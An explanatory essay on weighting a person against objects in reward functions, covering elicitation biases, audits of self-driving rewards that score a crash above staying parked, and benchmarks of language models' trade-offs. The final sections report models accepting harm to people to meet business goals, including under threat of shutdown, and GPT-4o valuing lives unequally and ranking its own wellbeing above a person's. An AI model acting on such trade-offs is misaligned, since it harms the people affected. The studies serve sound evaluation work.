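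Making an object's value grow with the number of people who can use it makes matters worse. If each object earns a point for every living person, ten people outside make each object worth 10 points, and 101 objects outweigh the eleventh person, who is inside. The interaction term protected the person inside only because no one else could enjoy the objects. It still gives the right answer for things that no one else can use, such as the medicine, but most of what people keep in storerooms would be useful to someone else.

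In reinforcement learning, a designer can make later rewards depend on earlier events in a similar way. The result that Shakerinava and colleagues proved for preferences that ignore the past includes the case of ordinary, single-number rewards. The utility of an event followed by a history is then

u(event, then history) = r(event) + Γ(event) × u(history)

Here r is the event's reward and Γ is a multiplier that can differ from event to event. If the person's death has a multiplier of zero, nothing that happens afterwards earns any reward. Rewards from before the death still count, so the robot earns more from saving objects if the person dies slowly. Suppose the person dies 500 steps after the robot turns away, and 400 saved objects earn 0.1 points each per step until then. At a discount factor of 0.99, the robot has collected about 3,974 points by the time the person dies, compared with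 1,000 for an immediate rescue.

Designers who multiply scores also have to watch for negative numbers. Suppose the person's condition ranges from 1 for unhurt to −1 for burned to death, and the designer multiplies it by the number of intact objects. Once the person is dead, every intact object subtracts a point, and the robot can raise its score by smashing the objects. Fishburn and Keeney proved in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* (1975) that if utility has no upper or lower limit, a function of the additive, multiplicative or related "quasi-additive" form must either be additive or reverse some preferences in this way.

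### Substitutes valued one at a time

The objects' values may not add up among themselves either. Suppose a household needs one ladder and has five. The first is worth 10 points to the household and each spare is worth 1, so the five together are worth 14 points rather than 50.

If a household's first ladder is worth 10 and each additional one adds 1, five ladders are worth 14. A designer can get this total by valuing all five together, or by valuing them in sequence and taking account of those already counted (10 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1). Scores that are correct for a single ladder can give the wrong total when added. Scoring each ladder by its worth to a household without one gives 10 per ladder and a total of 50. Scoring each by what the household would lose if that ladder burned and the other four survived gives 1 per ladder and a total of 5.

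The agricultural economists John Hoehn and Alan Randall studied this error in public policy, where programmes often have many parts. In *Aggregation and Disaggregation of Program Benefits in a Complex Policy Environment* (1982), they observed that analysts commonly value the parts as if they were independent. They called this practice "independent valuation and summation" in *A Theory of Benefit Cost Analysis for Complex Regulatory Programs* (1985). Different research teams often estimate the benefits of different parts, each ignoring the rest of the programme, and someone then adds up the figures.

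Hoehn and Randall compared separate valuation with a valid method in a case about air quality. Separate valuation overstated the total benefit by about 35% and the benefit of particular components by more than 400%. They also cite a study of freight regulation by Braeutigam and Noll, in which separate valuation misstated the net effect on welfare by 300 to 400%.

Hoehn and Randall found that the errors accumulated as the number of parts in a programme grew, rather than cancelling out. The errors consistently overstated the net benefits, so a programme that did more harm than good could appear worthwhile. They later summed up the problem in the title of a 1989 article, "Too Many Proposals Pass the Benefit Cost Test".

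Part of the reason is that people pay for everything out of one budget. Someone with $100 might pay $60 for any one of three improvements but could not pay $180 for all three. Hoehn and Randall point out that this budget effect arises even when the person's utility function is additive. A designer who weights each object by what people would pay for it alone therefore risks overvaluing the storeroom, even if the objects do not replace one another in use.

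Hoehn and Randall show that when goods are substitutes, adding up separate valuations overstates what people would pay for gains but understates the compensation they would need for losses. The ladders came out at 50 and 5 for the same reason.

Correcting for substitutes can change what the robot does. Suppose the 1,200 objects are chairs, with the first 100 worth one point each and the rest worth half a point each. The storeroom is then worth 650 points instead of 1,200, and the robot rescues the person. With more than 1,900 chairs, though, the storeroom would again be worth more than 1,000 points.

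### What independence leaves open

Suppose a designer passes every test. Their trade-off between any two attributes never depends on a third, they are indifferent between lotteries A and B, and none of their objects are substitutes. They also think a person is worth ten chairs. The theorems guarantee that an additive function represents these preferences exactly, with a weight of 10 for the person and 1 for each chair. The same guarantee would hold if the designer thought a person was worth ten million chairs.

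The theorems start from preferences and work out what form of function fits them. Fishburn takes a person's preferences as basic and does not define them in other terms. In *Energy Policy and Value Tradeoffs*, Keeney (1975) constructed a utility function with eleven attributes, including deaths, radioactive waste and electricity generated. The theory could establish the function's form, but how much electricity makes up for a death had to come from the preferences of whoever answered the questions. Their answer could be consistent with all their other answers and still be wrong.

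Someone who rejects every such exchange rate can still accept independence. A robot could, for example, always prefer the option with the higher chance of saving the person, and count objects only to break ties. Its ranking of the objects would be the same whether the person lives or dies, so it would satisfy mutual preferential independence. It would also be indifferent between lotteries A and B, since both give the person a 50% chance of survival and save the same number of objects on average. It would therefore pass the coin-flip test, as does the robot that leaves the person for 1,200 objects, but it would violate continuity.

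## Eliciting weights from people

The theorems don't determine the weights, so decision analysts get them by asking people questions, using four main methods. The same person's answers can produce very different weights under different methods. In the burning building example, the differences can be large enough to decide whether the robot rescues the person.

### Four ways to ask

The simplest method is direct importance rating, in which the designer rates each attribute, often on a scale from 0 to 100, and uses the ratings as weights. Suppose they sort the storeroom into categories such as furniture, tools and books, then rate the person 100 and each category 5. With thirty categories, the objects total 150 points, so the robot leaves the person if it can save all thirty, even though the person's rating is 20 times that of any category. Lower ratings help only up to a point, because on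 a scale of whole numbers the smallest rating above zero is 1, and 101 categories with that rating still outweigh the person.

In swing weighting, the designer compares specific improvements. They imagine the worst case, with the person dead and the storeroom burned, and pick the attribute they would most like to move from its worst level to its best. That improvement, or swing, gets the top weight, say 1,000. The designer then judges the value of every other swing as a fraction of the first.

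Suppose the designer treats the whole storeroom of 1,200 objects as one attribute and judges saving it to be worth one millionth as much as saving the person. The storeroom's weight is then 0.001, and each object's is 0.001/1,200, or about 0.00000083. A person is worth 1.2 billion objects, and saving the storeroom would justify a one-in-a-million risk of death.

In a trade-off judgment, the designer adjusts one outcome until it is exactly as good as another. Survival has only two levels and can't be adjusted, so the designer needs a finer scale that includes injuries. Let the person's score be 1 if unhurt and 0 if dead, and suppose a minor burn lowers it by 1/10,000. The designer compares a minor burn and an intact storeroom with no burn and the loss of m objects, and varies m until neither outcome is better. If the answer is 50, then

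W × 1/10,000 = 50 × w

where W is the person's weight and w is the weight of one object. A person is therefore worth 500,000 objects. With n attributes, n − 1 equations of this kind and a choice of unit are enough to fix all the weights. But the result depends on the score for the burn as much as on the 50 objects. If the designer had decided that a minor burn lowers the score by 1/1,000, the person would be worth only 50,000 objects.

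A lottery judgment compares a certain outcome with a gamble. For certain, the person lives and the storeroom burns. The gamble saves both with probability p and otherwise loses both. The designer looks for the p that makes the two options equally good. If utility is additive and the storeroom's total weight is S, then

W = p(W + S), so S/W = (1 − p)/p

A designer who values the storeroom at one millionth of a life should answer about 0.999999. An answer of 0.999 would value it a thousand times more highly, at about a thousandth of a life, yet the two probabilities may feel almost the same. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, warns that people give too much weight to certainty and treat the probabilities between zero and one as more alike than they are. Lottery judgments are therefore likely to be least reliable when one attribute matters far more than the other. Their advantage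 over the other three methods is that they account for the designer's attitude to risk.

### Why a weight needs a range

Analysts usually score an attribute from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, counting only the levels that could occur in the decision at hand. If the storeroom doubles in size and each object is worth the same, going from 0 to 1 saves twice as much, so the storeroom's weight should double. Morton and Fasolo give the example of choosing a flat in London. If all the flats are cramped, they differ little in size, and space should get a low weight even from someone who cares a great deal about it.

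The same applies to a person's safety. Suppose a designer rates safety 100 and the storeroom 5. If the safety scale runs from certain death to certain survival, the storeroom is worth a twentieth of a life. If the robot's choices only move the risk of death between zero and 1 in 1,000, the 100 points stand for a thousandth of a life, and the storeroom is worth 1/20,000 of a life. A designer who was asked only "How important is safety?" could have meant either. Morton and Fasolo consider such questions meaningless and refuse to answer them.

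Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, observes that most people will confidently say that life is more important than money, but then feel tricked when asked whether they would spend $100,000 to extend a random patient's life by an hour.

Giving each object its own weight makes the total rise automatically with the number of objects, but that total may not match the designer's judgment when the number is much larger. The designer who arrived at 0.00000083 was thinking about 1,200 objects. If the robot uses that weight unchanged where there are 1.2 billion objects, they add up to 1,000 points and equal a life, a judgment the designer never made. Asked about 1.2 billion objects directly, the designer might say that saving them all is worth a thousandth of a life, or that no number of objects is worth a life.

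Few robots will ever have that many objects to protect, but splitting and duration would lower the number needed.

Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, describes 12 common mistakes people make when deciding how much of one objective makes up for another. In a 1992 book that Baron quotes, Keeney called paying too little attention to the range "the most common critical mistake".

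Another mistake relevant to the robot is giving weight to things that are only means to an end. A working sprinkler is useful because it protects people and objects. If the designer scores the sprinkler as well as the people and objects, they count the same benefit twice. Baron reports that people struggle to separate means from ends, and still value the means even when the end is held constant.

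### Do people adjust for the range?

Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared three of the four methods in two experiments. Baron describes a task about jobs in which starting salaries ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. Annual holiday ranged from 10 to 20 days in one version and from 5 to 25 days in another. The second range is twice as wide, so holiday should have received about twice as much weight relative to salary.

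With direct importance ratings, the relative weight of holiday did not increase. Suppose someone rates holiday half as important as salary in both versions. The full range of holiday is then worth $5,000 either way, so a day off is worth $500 in the first version and $250 in the second. Swing weights and trade-off judgments responded to the range, but less than they should have. Trade-off judgments also gave more weight to the most important attribute than the other two methods did.

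Von Nitzsch and Weber had reached a similar result in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993). They compared direct ratios with a statistical regression procedure. People adjusted their weights too little for the range under both, though the regression reduced the error. Von Nitzsch and Weber also found that weights based on people's own intuitive range were no better than weights based on ranges the researchers supplied, which counts against defending direct ratings on the grounds that people already have a sensible range in mind.

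The error can be very large when people are asked about deaths and injuries. Baron describes a study in which Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people to rate the seriousness of various types of death as a multiple of a standard sum of money. The sum was $10,000 for some people and $1,000,000 for others. Both groups gave about the same multiples, so the group given the larger sum in effect valued the same deaths at about a hundred times as much.

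In another study that Baron cites, Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips asked what people would pay for car safety devices. People offered only about 20% more to cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000. If they would pay $100 for the smaller cut and $120 for the larger, they value each prevented injury at $2.5 million in the first case and $1 million in the second. An analyst could report either figure, and could get a higher one by asking about an even smaller cut in risk.

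Baron's explanation is that people respond to the importance of a type of good and pay little attention to its quantity. Morton and Fasolo partly blame feeling, which does not grow in proportion to the loss. Most people don't feel a hundred times as bad about 200,000 dead birds as about 2,000.

Baron reports a suggestion by Weber and Borcherding that people are reluctant to call one attribute a tiny fraction as important as another, and so give too much weight to the minor ones. This is a particular problem for a designer comparing a person with a vase, because the correct ratio may be in the millions and the mistake would favour the vase.

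### Splitting and the pull towards equal weights

Splitting an attribute can also distort the weights people give. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives that were divided into three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives broken down in more detail. This splitting bias appeared with several weighting methods, though it was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred the weights from judgments of whole options.

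Weber and colleagues thought that spelling out an attribute makes it more noticeable and easier to bring to mind. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, proposed that people start by dividing the weight equally among the attributes in front of them and then fail to move far enough from that starting point. A simplified version of the idea is

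stated weight = a/n + (1 − a) × true weight

where the weights add up to 1, n is the number of attributes, and a measures the pull towards equal shares.

Suppose a designer truly values the storeroom at a millionth of a life, and a is only 0.1. If the designer compares one person with one storeroom, the stated weights are about 0.95 for the person and 0.05 for the storeroom, making the storeroom worth about a nineteenth of a life. If the designer lists thirty categories of object next to the person, the objects' total weight rises to about 0.097, making them worth roughly a ninth of a life. Comparing the person with the storeroom as a whole, and only then dividing the storeroom's share among categories, would at least stop the number of categories from affecting the person's weight.

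Jacobi and Hobbs asked employees of an electric utility to weight the environmental and economic effects of plans for expanding the power system. Each employee did this twice, once with the attributes in a single list and once in a hierarchy. The results fitted the idea that people start from equal shares, and the researchers used their model to estimate what the weights would have been without this bias.

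This kind of correction may work well when no attribute is vastly more important than another, but it could go badly wrong with a person and a storeroom. Suppose the analyst uses the simplified formula and estimates a at 0.09 when it is 0.1. The corrected weight for the storeroom is (0.05 − 0.045)/0.91, or about 0.0055. That is much better than 0.05, but still more than 5,000 times the designer's true value of a millionth.

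In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) challenged how researchers had studied these biases. Using data from earlier experiments, they showed that averages over large groups do not describe how individuals behave and tend towards equal weights. If one person divides the weight 80 to 20 and another divides it 20 to 80, the average is an even split, which matches neither person's weights.

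Averaging people's weights could distort a reward function based on a survey. Suppose nine people value the storeroom at a millionth of a life and a tenth person values it as highly as a life. If each person's weights for the storeroom and a life sum to 1, the average weights are about 0.05 and 0.95, which makes the storeroom worth about a nineteenth of a life. A robot using these averages would take risks to save the stored objects that nine of the ten people would reject, and the tenth would still think it undervalued the objects.

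In a later experiment, Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen found that dividing an attribute can either raise or lower its weight (*Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, 2001). They proposed that people's answers mostly reflect how they rank the attributes, and only partly how much more they care about one than another. Weights based on rank alone do little to protect a person whom the designer ranks first. If the person is ranked above thirty categories of object, and first place gets 31 points, second place 30 and so on, the second and third places together have 59 points and outweigh the person.

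A designer therefore cannot predict from the experiments which way their own answers will shift. They can find out by weighting the storeroom as a whole, then weighting its parts separately, and comparing the totals.

### Choosing between whole outcomes

Some designers of reward functions, including Shi and Knox, infer the weights from people's choices between whole sequences of events. Choosing is easier than naming a ratio, but the two methods can produce different weights.

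Baron describes an experiment by Tversky, Sattath and Slovic on two safety programmes, one of which saved more lives and cost more. Most people who saw both costs chose the programme that saved more lives. Others saw everything except that programme's cost and filled in the figure that would make the two equally good. Their figures were lower than the actual cost, which implies that they would have chosen the cheaper programme. People seem to give more weight to the more important attribute when they choose between options than when they fill in a value to make the options equal.

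Baron considers this a distortion of choice, since people seem to neglect the quantities. Someone who believes lives should come first could reply that the matching task distorts their values, because it requires them to name a price. The experiment shows that the two methods give different results, but not which method is right.

Choices also reveal an exchange rate only if some favor the person and others favor the objects. Someone who saves the person instead of 1,200 objects has shown only that W is more than 1,200 times w. More answers of this kind would fit a ratio of 1,300 and a ratio of a billion equally well.

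Questions about small risks can narrow the range and give it an upper bound. Suppose the designer would not accept an extra 1% risk of one person's death to save 400 objects, but would accept an extra risk of one in ten million. With additive values, the first answer means that a person is worth more than 40,000 objects, and the second means less than 4 billion, which is still a wide range.

Having people rate whole options might also keep them from neglecting ranges. Beattie and Baron found in 1991 that ratings usually gave the same trade-offs whatever range they showed people, but Mellers and Cooke later found that the range affected the trade-offs in similar tasks. Baron's later experiments made him more pessimistic, because people judged a change as a proportion of the total. In one part of his study, 53 people said how much they would pay for a shorter trip to the shop. An hour's travel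 was worth about $16 to them when buying a $90 CD player and about $29 when buying a $270 television. A designer might likewise think that ten objects matter more in a storeroom of twenty than in one of 1,200.

### People who refuse to trade

Some people will not answer any of these questions, because they think no benefit could make up for the loss of a life. Baron and Spranca (1997) called this kind of value a protected value. They proposed that protected values come from rules about what a person may do "whatever the consequences", rather than from judgments about how good the consequences are. People with such a value tend to say that destroying one species is as bad as destroying a hundred. They also tend to say that they should not buy shares in a company that violates the value, even if someone else would buy them anyway.

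Fiske and Tetlock (1997) wrote about taboo trade-offs. In *Incorporating Value Trade-offs into Community-Based Environmental Risk Decisions*, Gregory (2002) reports Tetlock's view that people take offence when asked to measure one thing of value in terms of something fundamentally different, such as a child's health in money. They see the request as a threat to the way society is organised. Tetlock therefore expects politicians to delay such decisions, hide their part in them or avoid recommendations that others could trace to them. A reward designer who picks a weight of 1,000 because it looks safely large has also avoided the question of how the two values compare.

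Gregory gives other reasons for refusing. Some people feel they don't know enough to answer responsibly, and others think the decision belongs to elected officials. Neither group has said that a life is worth infinitely more than anything else.

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, ran seven experiments to test whether people who refuse to trade really mean it. In the first, 50 students considered 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or exposing steelworkers to hazardous chemicals. In 57% of their answers, they said the action was unacceptable however great the benefits. An interviewer then asked them to try to think of benefits that would justify each of these actions. They could do so for about half of them but changed only about 10% of their answers.

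A later experiment found a stronger effect. Among people who had to think of counterexamples for half of the actions, the share of protected answers fell from 48% to 34% for those actions and hardly changed for the others.

In another experiment, 49 people decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from stomach aches to deaths and extinctions, and the benefits ranged from cheaper wheat to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. The table shows how often people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain, split by whether they had said that no risk of that harm was acceptable for that benefit.

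| Probability of harm | Approval by people who accepted some risk | Approval by people who said they accepted none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86% | 43% |

People who said they would accept no risk still approved the wheat in 43% of cases when the harm was very unlikely. Baron and Leshner acknowledge that these people may have treated one in ten million as zero, so in the last experiment they varied the number of harms as well as the probability. People with protected values were more willing to act when there were fewer harms, even though such values are not supposed to depend on quantity. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held".

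The evidence does not fully support that conclusion for a life and a storeroom. The experiments on counterexamples asked whether any benefit could justify an action, and that benefit could be saving more of the same thing. In the experiment where thinking of counterexamples had the stronger effect, people considered this question for 51 protected answers. They suggested an exchange of like for like, such as lives for lives, in 20 cases and named a different kind of good in only nine. Someone who would let one person die to save ten others, but not to save any number of vases, would seem to have given up a protected value but would still refuse the trade that the robot faces.

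The wheat experiment involved different kinds of goods, but more than half of the refusals persisted even at the smallest risk. Some refusals are probably hasty generalisations that people would take back after thinking about a tiny risk. Others may be settled views, and a survey cannot show whether they are correct.

Designers also have to decide how to handle survey respondents who refuse to trade a life for any amount of smaller values. If one respondent gives a life infinite weight, the average is infinite and everyone else's answers make no difference. If the designer drops that respondent, the average represents only the people who were willing to trade. Replacing the refusal with a very large number assigns that respondent an exchange rate they rejected.

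### A procedure for reward designers

A designer who wants to use an additive reward can reduce these errors by taking the following steps.

1. Write down the range of every attribute, including the largest number of objects the robot could meet, how long it will collect rewards for them, and the smallest and largest risks to a person that its choices could create. Remove attributes that matter only as a means to others on the list.

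2. Compare people with all the objects together before dividing the objects' share among categories. Ask for a ratio, and allow answers as small as one in a billion. A scale from 0 to 100 rules them out in advance.

3. Ask again by a different route. Suppose a minor burn is as bad as losing 50 objects, a serious injury is as bad as 100 minor burns, and a death is as bad as 100 serious injuries. A death is then as bad as losing 500,000 objects. If the designer's swing weights gave 1.2 billion, at least one answer has to change. Baron reports that people who revised inconsistent answers about health in this way raised no serious objections, and that different measures then agreed more often.

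4. Double the number of objects and repeat the question, then split one category in two and repeat it again. If each object is worth the same, doubling the number should double the objects' total weight, while splitting a category should leave it unchanged. If the answers don't move in this way, find out whether the designer overlooked the quantity or really thinks that further objects are worth less.

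5. Turn the weights back into decisions. With a ratio of 500,000 to 1, the robot would accept a risk of death of up to 0.24% to save 1,200 objects. Ask whether that is acceptable, and ask the same about the largest storeroom on the list.

6. If several people answer, keep their weights separate and check what the robot would do under each set. Record refusals along with the reasons for them, and ask whether the person would still refuse if the risk were one in ten million.

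7. Store the range alongside the weights, and repeat the questions before using the robot anywhere that falls outside it.

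## Reading exchange rates out of reward functions and trained models

Elicitation turns people's judgments into weights. An audit works backward from a finished system to find out what it would trade for what. People can then decide whether they would have agreed to those trades.

If the system has a written reward function, an auditor can check it with arithmetic alone. They pick outcomes that almost everyone would rank in the same order, add up the reward for each, and see whether the totals give that order. They also calculate how much risk of a bad outcome the function allows for the chance of a good one, because a function can rank outcomes correctly and still reward terrible risks, as the robot's did with 400 objects in the storeroom.

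### Driving rewards that prefer a crash

Knox and colleagues carried out this kind of audit on self-driving car research in 2021. They collected 19 papers, including every one they could find from leading robotics and machine learning venues and some from venues that specialise in driving, and examined ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run, so they got the missing details for the other nine from the researchers. They could audit nine of the ten reward functions, but not the tenth, because cars in that task apparently could not crash.

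For each of the nine reward functions, they estimated the return from three drives. In one, the car stays parked; in another, it reaches its destination; and in the third, it drives well until halfway there and then crashes. Almost anyone would rank arriving above staying parked, and staying parked above crashing. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

One of the seven came with CARLA, a driving simulator that several of the other papers also used. It gave 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It deducted 2 points for leaving the lane completely and 0.00002 points for total collision damage, the same amount it gave for 0.02 millimetres of progress. On a one-kilometre route, a car that leaves its lane and crashes halfway at 60 km/h gets about 500 + 3 − 2 = 501 points, while a parked car gets none.

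All seven rewards still ranked arriving above crashing, so a car that could drive well would gain nothing by crashing. The problem arises when it can't drive well, as in a storm. People sometimes decide not to drive then, but a car with one of these rewards would always set off, because even a guaranteed crash halfway scores more than staying at home. One of the seven papers presented its task as a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues accept that real-world safety standards do not apply to it.

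Two reward functions ranked the three drives correctly. To find out how much risk these accepted, Knox and colleagues used the continuity axiom as a measuring tool. They looked for the probability p of arriving safely at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the return. One of the two rewards came from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues, who trained a car to cross junctions. It deducted 0.01 points for every step of 0.2 seconds, deducted 10 for a collision and paid 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed a path of about 20 metres, a successful crossing time of four seconds and a time limit of 20 seconds. The returns are then

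- arrive: 20 steps and the payment for arriving, or −0.2 + 1 = 0.8
- crash: 10 steps and a collision, or −0.1 − 10 = −10.1
- parked: 100 steps until time runs out, or −1

Solving the equation gives

p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

The reward function therefore favours driving whenever the chance of a crash is below 16.5%. At 16.5%, the car completes about five crossings for every crash and travels only 0.11 km between crashes.

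Knox and colleagues compared these distances with estimates for American drivers. The law allows 16- and 17-year-olds to drive but forbids anyone to drive drunk, so the highest crash rate that society accepts lies roughly between the rates for sober and drunk teenagers. The strictest of the nine reward functions allowed a crash about once a kilometre, which is about 2,000 times the estimated rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds.

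The same equation shows how far the weights were from acceptable ones. If the penalty for a collision in the junction task is C points, the indifference point is (C − 0.9)/1.8 successful crossings per crash. The drunk teenagers crash roughly once every 2,000 km, or once every 100,000 crossings. To require the car to match even that rate, the penalty would have had to be about 180,000 instead of 10.

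The time limit also affects how much risk the reward function allows. When something blocked the car's view of the junction, Isele and colleagues raised the limit to 60 seconds, which increases the penalty for staying parked from 1 point to 3. If nothing else changes, the reward function then allows a crash every 47 metres, so it allows more than twice as much risk at junctions where the car can see less.

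Knox and colleagues left out discounting, which they regard as part of the learning method rather than the goal. Including it makes little difference here, since a discount factor of 0.99 per step raises the distance between crashes from 0.11 km to about 0.14 km.

These figures describe what the rewards favoured, not how the trained cars drove. The researchers had adjusted the reward weights until the cars drove acceptably in simulation. A designer who works this way can miss a bad exchange rate, because they see only the situations that come up in the simulator.

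### Penalties that stop the car from learning

Researchers kept crash penalties low so that cars would keep driving while they learned. A car crashes often early in training, so a penalty of 180,000 would make staying parked the right choice at that stage. The car might then stay parked and never get the practice it needs to improve.

Knox and colleagues reply that this confuses the goal with the training method. The largest penalty the car can learn from depends on how well it currently drives, but the value of avoiding a crash does not. They suggest setting the true penalty by deciding what risk would be acceptable on real roads, then starting training with a smaller penalty and raising it to the true value as the car improves. A designer could also start with a car that already drives reasonably well.

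This answers the objection in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not test it and left that to future research. In experiments by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, larger penalties slowed learning, which suggests that the difficulty is real. Even so, a designer who follows the suggestion has to write down the true penalty, and an auditor can check it. If the designer instead sets a single low penalty to help the car learn, there is no record of how bad they think a crash is.

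Knox and colleagues also propose measuring every attribute in money. The reward would be the expected change in net profit for everyone the drive affects, including people outside the car. The terms would then share a unit and need no further weights. Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, using a figure called the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation set this figure at $11.6 million in 2020.

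If the 1,200 objects in the storeroom are worth $100 each, they are worth $120,000 together, and a robot using the department's figure would accept up to about a 1% risk of the person's death to save the objects. This limit is far stricter than the original reward function's, and anyone can see where the figure came from. But the figure is based on what people pay to avoid small risks, so applying it to near-certain death is an extrapolation. And at $100 an object, more than 116,000 objects would still outweigh the person.

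### Language models that protect both or neither

Language models have no such formula to inspect. Developers may train them with written rewards, including checklists, but none of the finished model's billions of numbers is the weight assigned to a person. An auditor has to offer the model choices and infer its exchange rates from the answers.

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gives models the role of a manager with a goal, such as increasing a farm's crop yield. The model must choose between an option that meets the goal but causes harm and a harmless option that performs worse. In 1,428 scenarios the harm falls on people. In another 1,012 it falls only on cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, and the benefits clearly outweigh the damage. A model that distinguishes people from objects should avoid the harm to people and accept the damage to objects.

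The harms to people included minor injuries, temporary illness, lost jobs, anxiety and eviction, but not death. They affected either 5% or 15% of the people involved. The scenarios also put pressure on the model. In them, the harm was hard to trace, competitors were already doing the same thing, or the model would be shut down if it missed its target.

The table shows how often each model avoided harming people and how often it accepted damage to objects. The gap is the sum of these two percentages minus 100, calculated before rounding. It measures how much more often the model accepted damage to objects than harm to people.

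| Model | Avoided harm to people | Accepted damage to objects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7% | 98% | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21% | 97% | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, limited reasoning | 34% | 48% | −17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% | 41 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 89% | 42% | 30 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 87% | 44% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% | 9 |

A model that always met its goal would score 0% and 100%, and a model that always avoided damage would score 100% and 0%. Both would have a gap of zero, because neither takes any account of whether a person or a chair is at risk. Claude Sonnet 4 came close to always avoiding damage, and Qwen3-8B came close to always meeting its goal. GPT-4o distinguished people from objects better than either of them, but still failed to avoid harming people in more than half of the scenarios. (The negative gap for Gemini with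 limited reasoning is unreliable, because that version often failed to answer in the required format and the researchers counted missing answers as failures.)

We can't tell from Claude Sonnet 4's score of 96% whether it would save the person in the burning building over the furniture, because each scenario compares a harm with a business goal, and none compares a person with an object. Claude Sonnet 4 usually ranked both the person and the furniture above the goal, which leaves their order relative to each other unknown. The same is true when a model ranks both below the goal. We can infer that a model puts people ahead of furniture only if it ranks people above the goal and furniture below it.

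When Simhi and colleagues asked the models which option was more harmful to people, their ratings were broadly similar to those of human volunteers. In the scenarios with harm to people, the models' average ratings ranged from 1.1 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant that the option that met the goal was much more harmful. The human average was 2.1. Simhi and colleagues conclude that the models recognise harm but give it the wrong priority.

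All the models became more careful when the harm affected 15% of people instead of 5%. GPT-4o, Gemini and the Qwen models were also more willing to cause harm when the benefit was 50% instead of 10%, as we would expect if they were trading harm against benefit. The size of the benefit made little difference to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A rule against causing harm would produce this result, but so would a very high weight on harm over this range of benefits.

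Adding an instruction to achieve the goal because "nothing else matters" lowered scores for avoiding harm to people. Gemini's score fell from 56% to under 1%, GPT-4o's from 44% to 9%, GPT-5's with high reasoning from 87% to 76%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 96% to 90%. Some change is unsurprising because the instruction asks for a different priority. Still, whoever writes a model's instructions can alter its exchange rate between people and profit with one sentence.

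### People who are in little danger

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a choice closer to the robot's. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, they asked nine models whether to deal first with a person or animal in almost no danger or with an object about to be damaged. In one scene, a healthy girl is playing in ankle-deep seawater and a professional camera is lying in the same water. A robot can deal with only one at a time, and the other has to wait 30 seconds.

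GPT-5.6 Sol dealt with the person or animal first in 31% of its answers, compared with 44% for MiniMax M3, 47% for Qwen3.5-27B and 14% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the camera scene, GPT-5.6 Sol explained that human safety takes priority over equipment. Four human raters never dealt with the person or animal first, partly because Li and colleagues took reviewers' preference for saving the object into account when selecting the scenes. They do not claim that saving the camera is the morally correct choice.

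The models could generally identify the greater harm. When the researchers replaced the person or animal with a sturdy object, the models usually saved the more fragile object. When the researchers put the person or animal in real danger, the models shifted towards saving them, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so every time. Some models judged the risks correctly when asked directly but chose against that judgment. The researchers picked eight scenes because models often put the person or animal first in them. In these scenes, Qwen3.5-27B always ranked the risks correctly but still chose the person or animal 58% of the time.

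The models' written reasoning may explain why, since it often included a general principle, such as that living beings come before property. Adding a principle like this to the reasoning made four models 19 to 38 percentage points more likely to choose the person or animal, while adding reminders of the facts changed their choices by at most about 5 points. When three Qwen models had written such a principle themselves, removing it made them 10 to 15 points less likely to choose the person or animal.

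An additive value function multiplies the person's weight by the change in their risk. If moving the girl makes her no safer, even an enormous weight adds nothing, so the camera comes first. A model that moves her anyway seems to be responding to a person's presence rather than to how much danger she is in. That rule would protect the person in the burning building, but a robot that followed it consistently might never save any objects while a person was nearby.

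### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure exchange rates directly. They described two outcomes to a model and asked it to reply with only "A" or "B". They usually repeated each question ten times, and they asked it with the outcomes in both orders. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², chosen so that the following formula matched the model's answers as closely as possible:

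P(model picks x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If two outcomes have the same average utility, the model picks each half the time. The further apart the averages are relative to the variances, the more consistently the model picks the outcome with the higher average.

To get exchange rates, the researchers used outcomes that consisted of different quantities of the same good, such as lives saved in a particular country. For each good they fitted a logarithmic curve:

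U(N) = a ln(N) + b

N is the quantity, a measures how strongly the model's utility depends on quantity, and b is the utility of a single unit. Two quantities of different goods are worth the same when their curves give the same utility. By this method, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, and one atheist's life about as much as the lives of ten Christians. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

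These ratios depend heavily on a. If two goods have the same a but different values of b, the exchange rate between them is

e^(difference in b / a)

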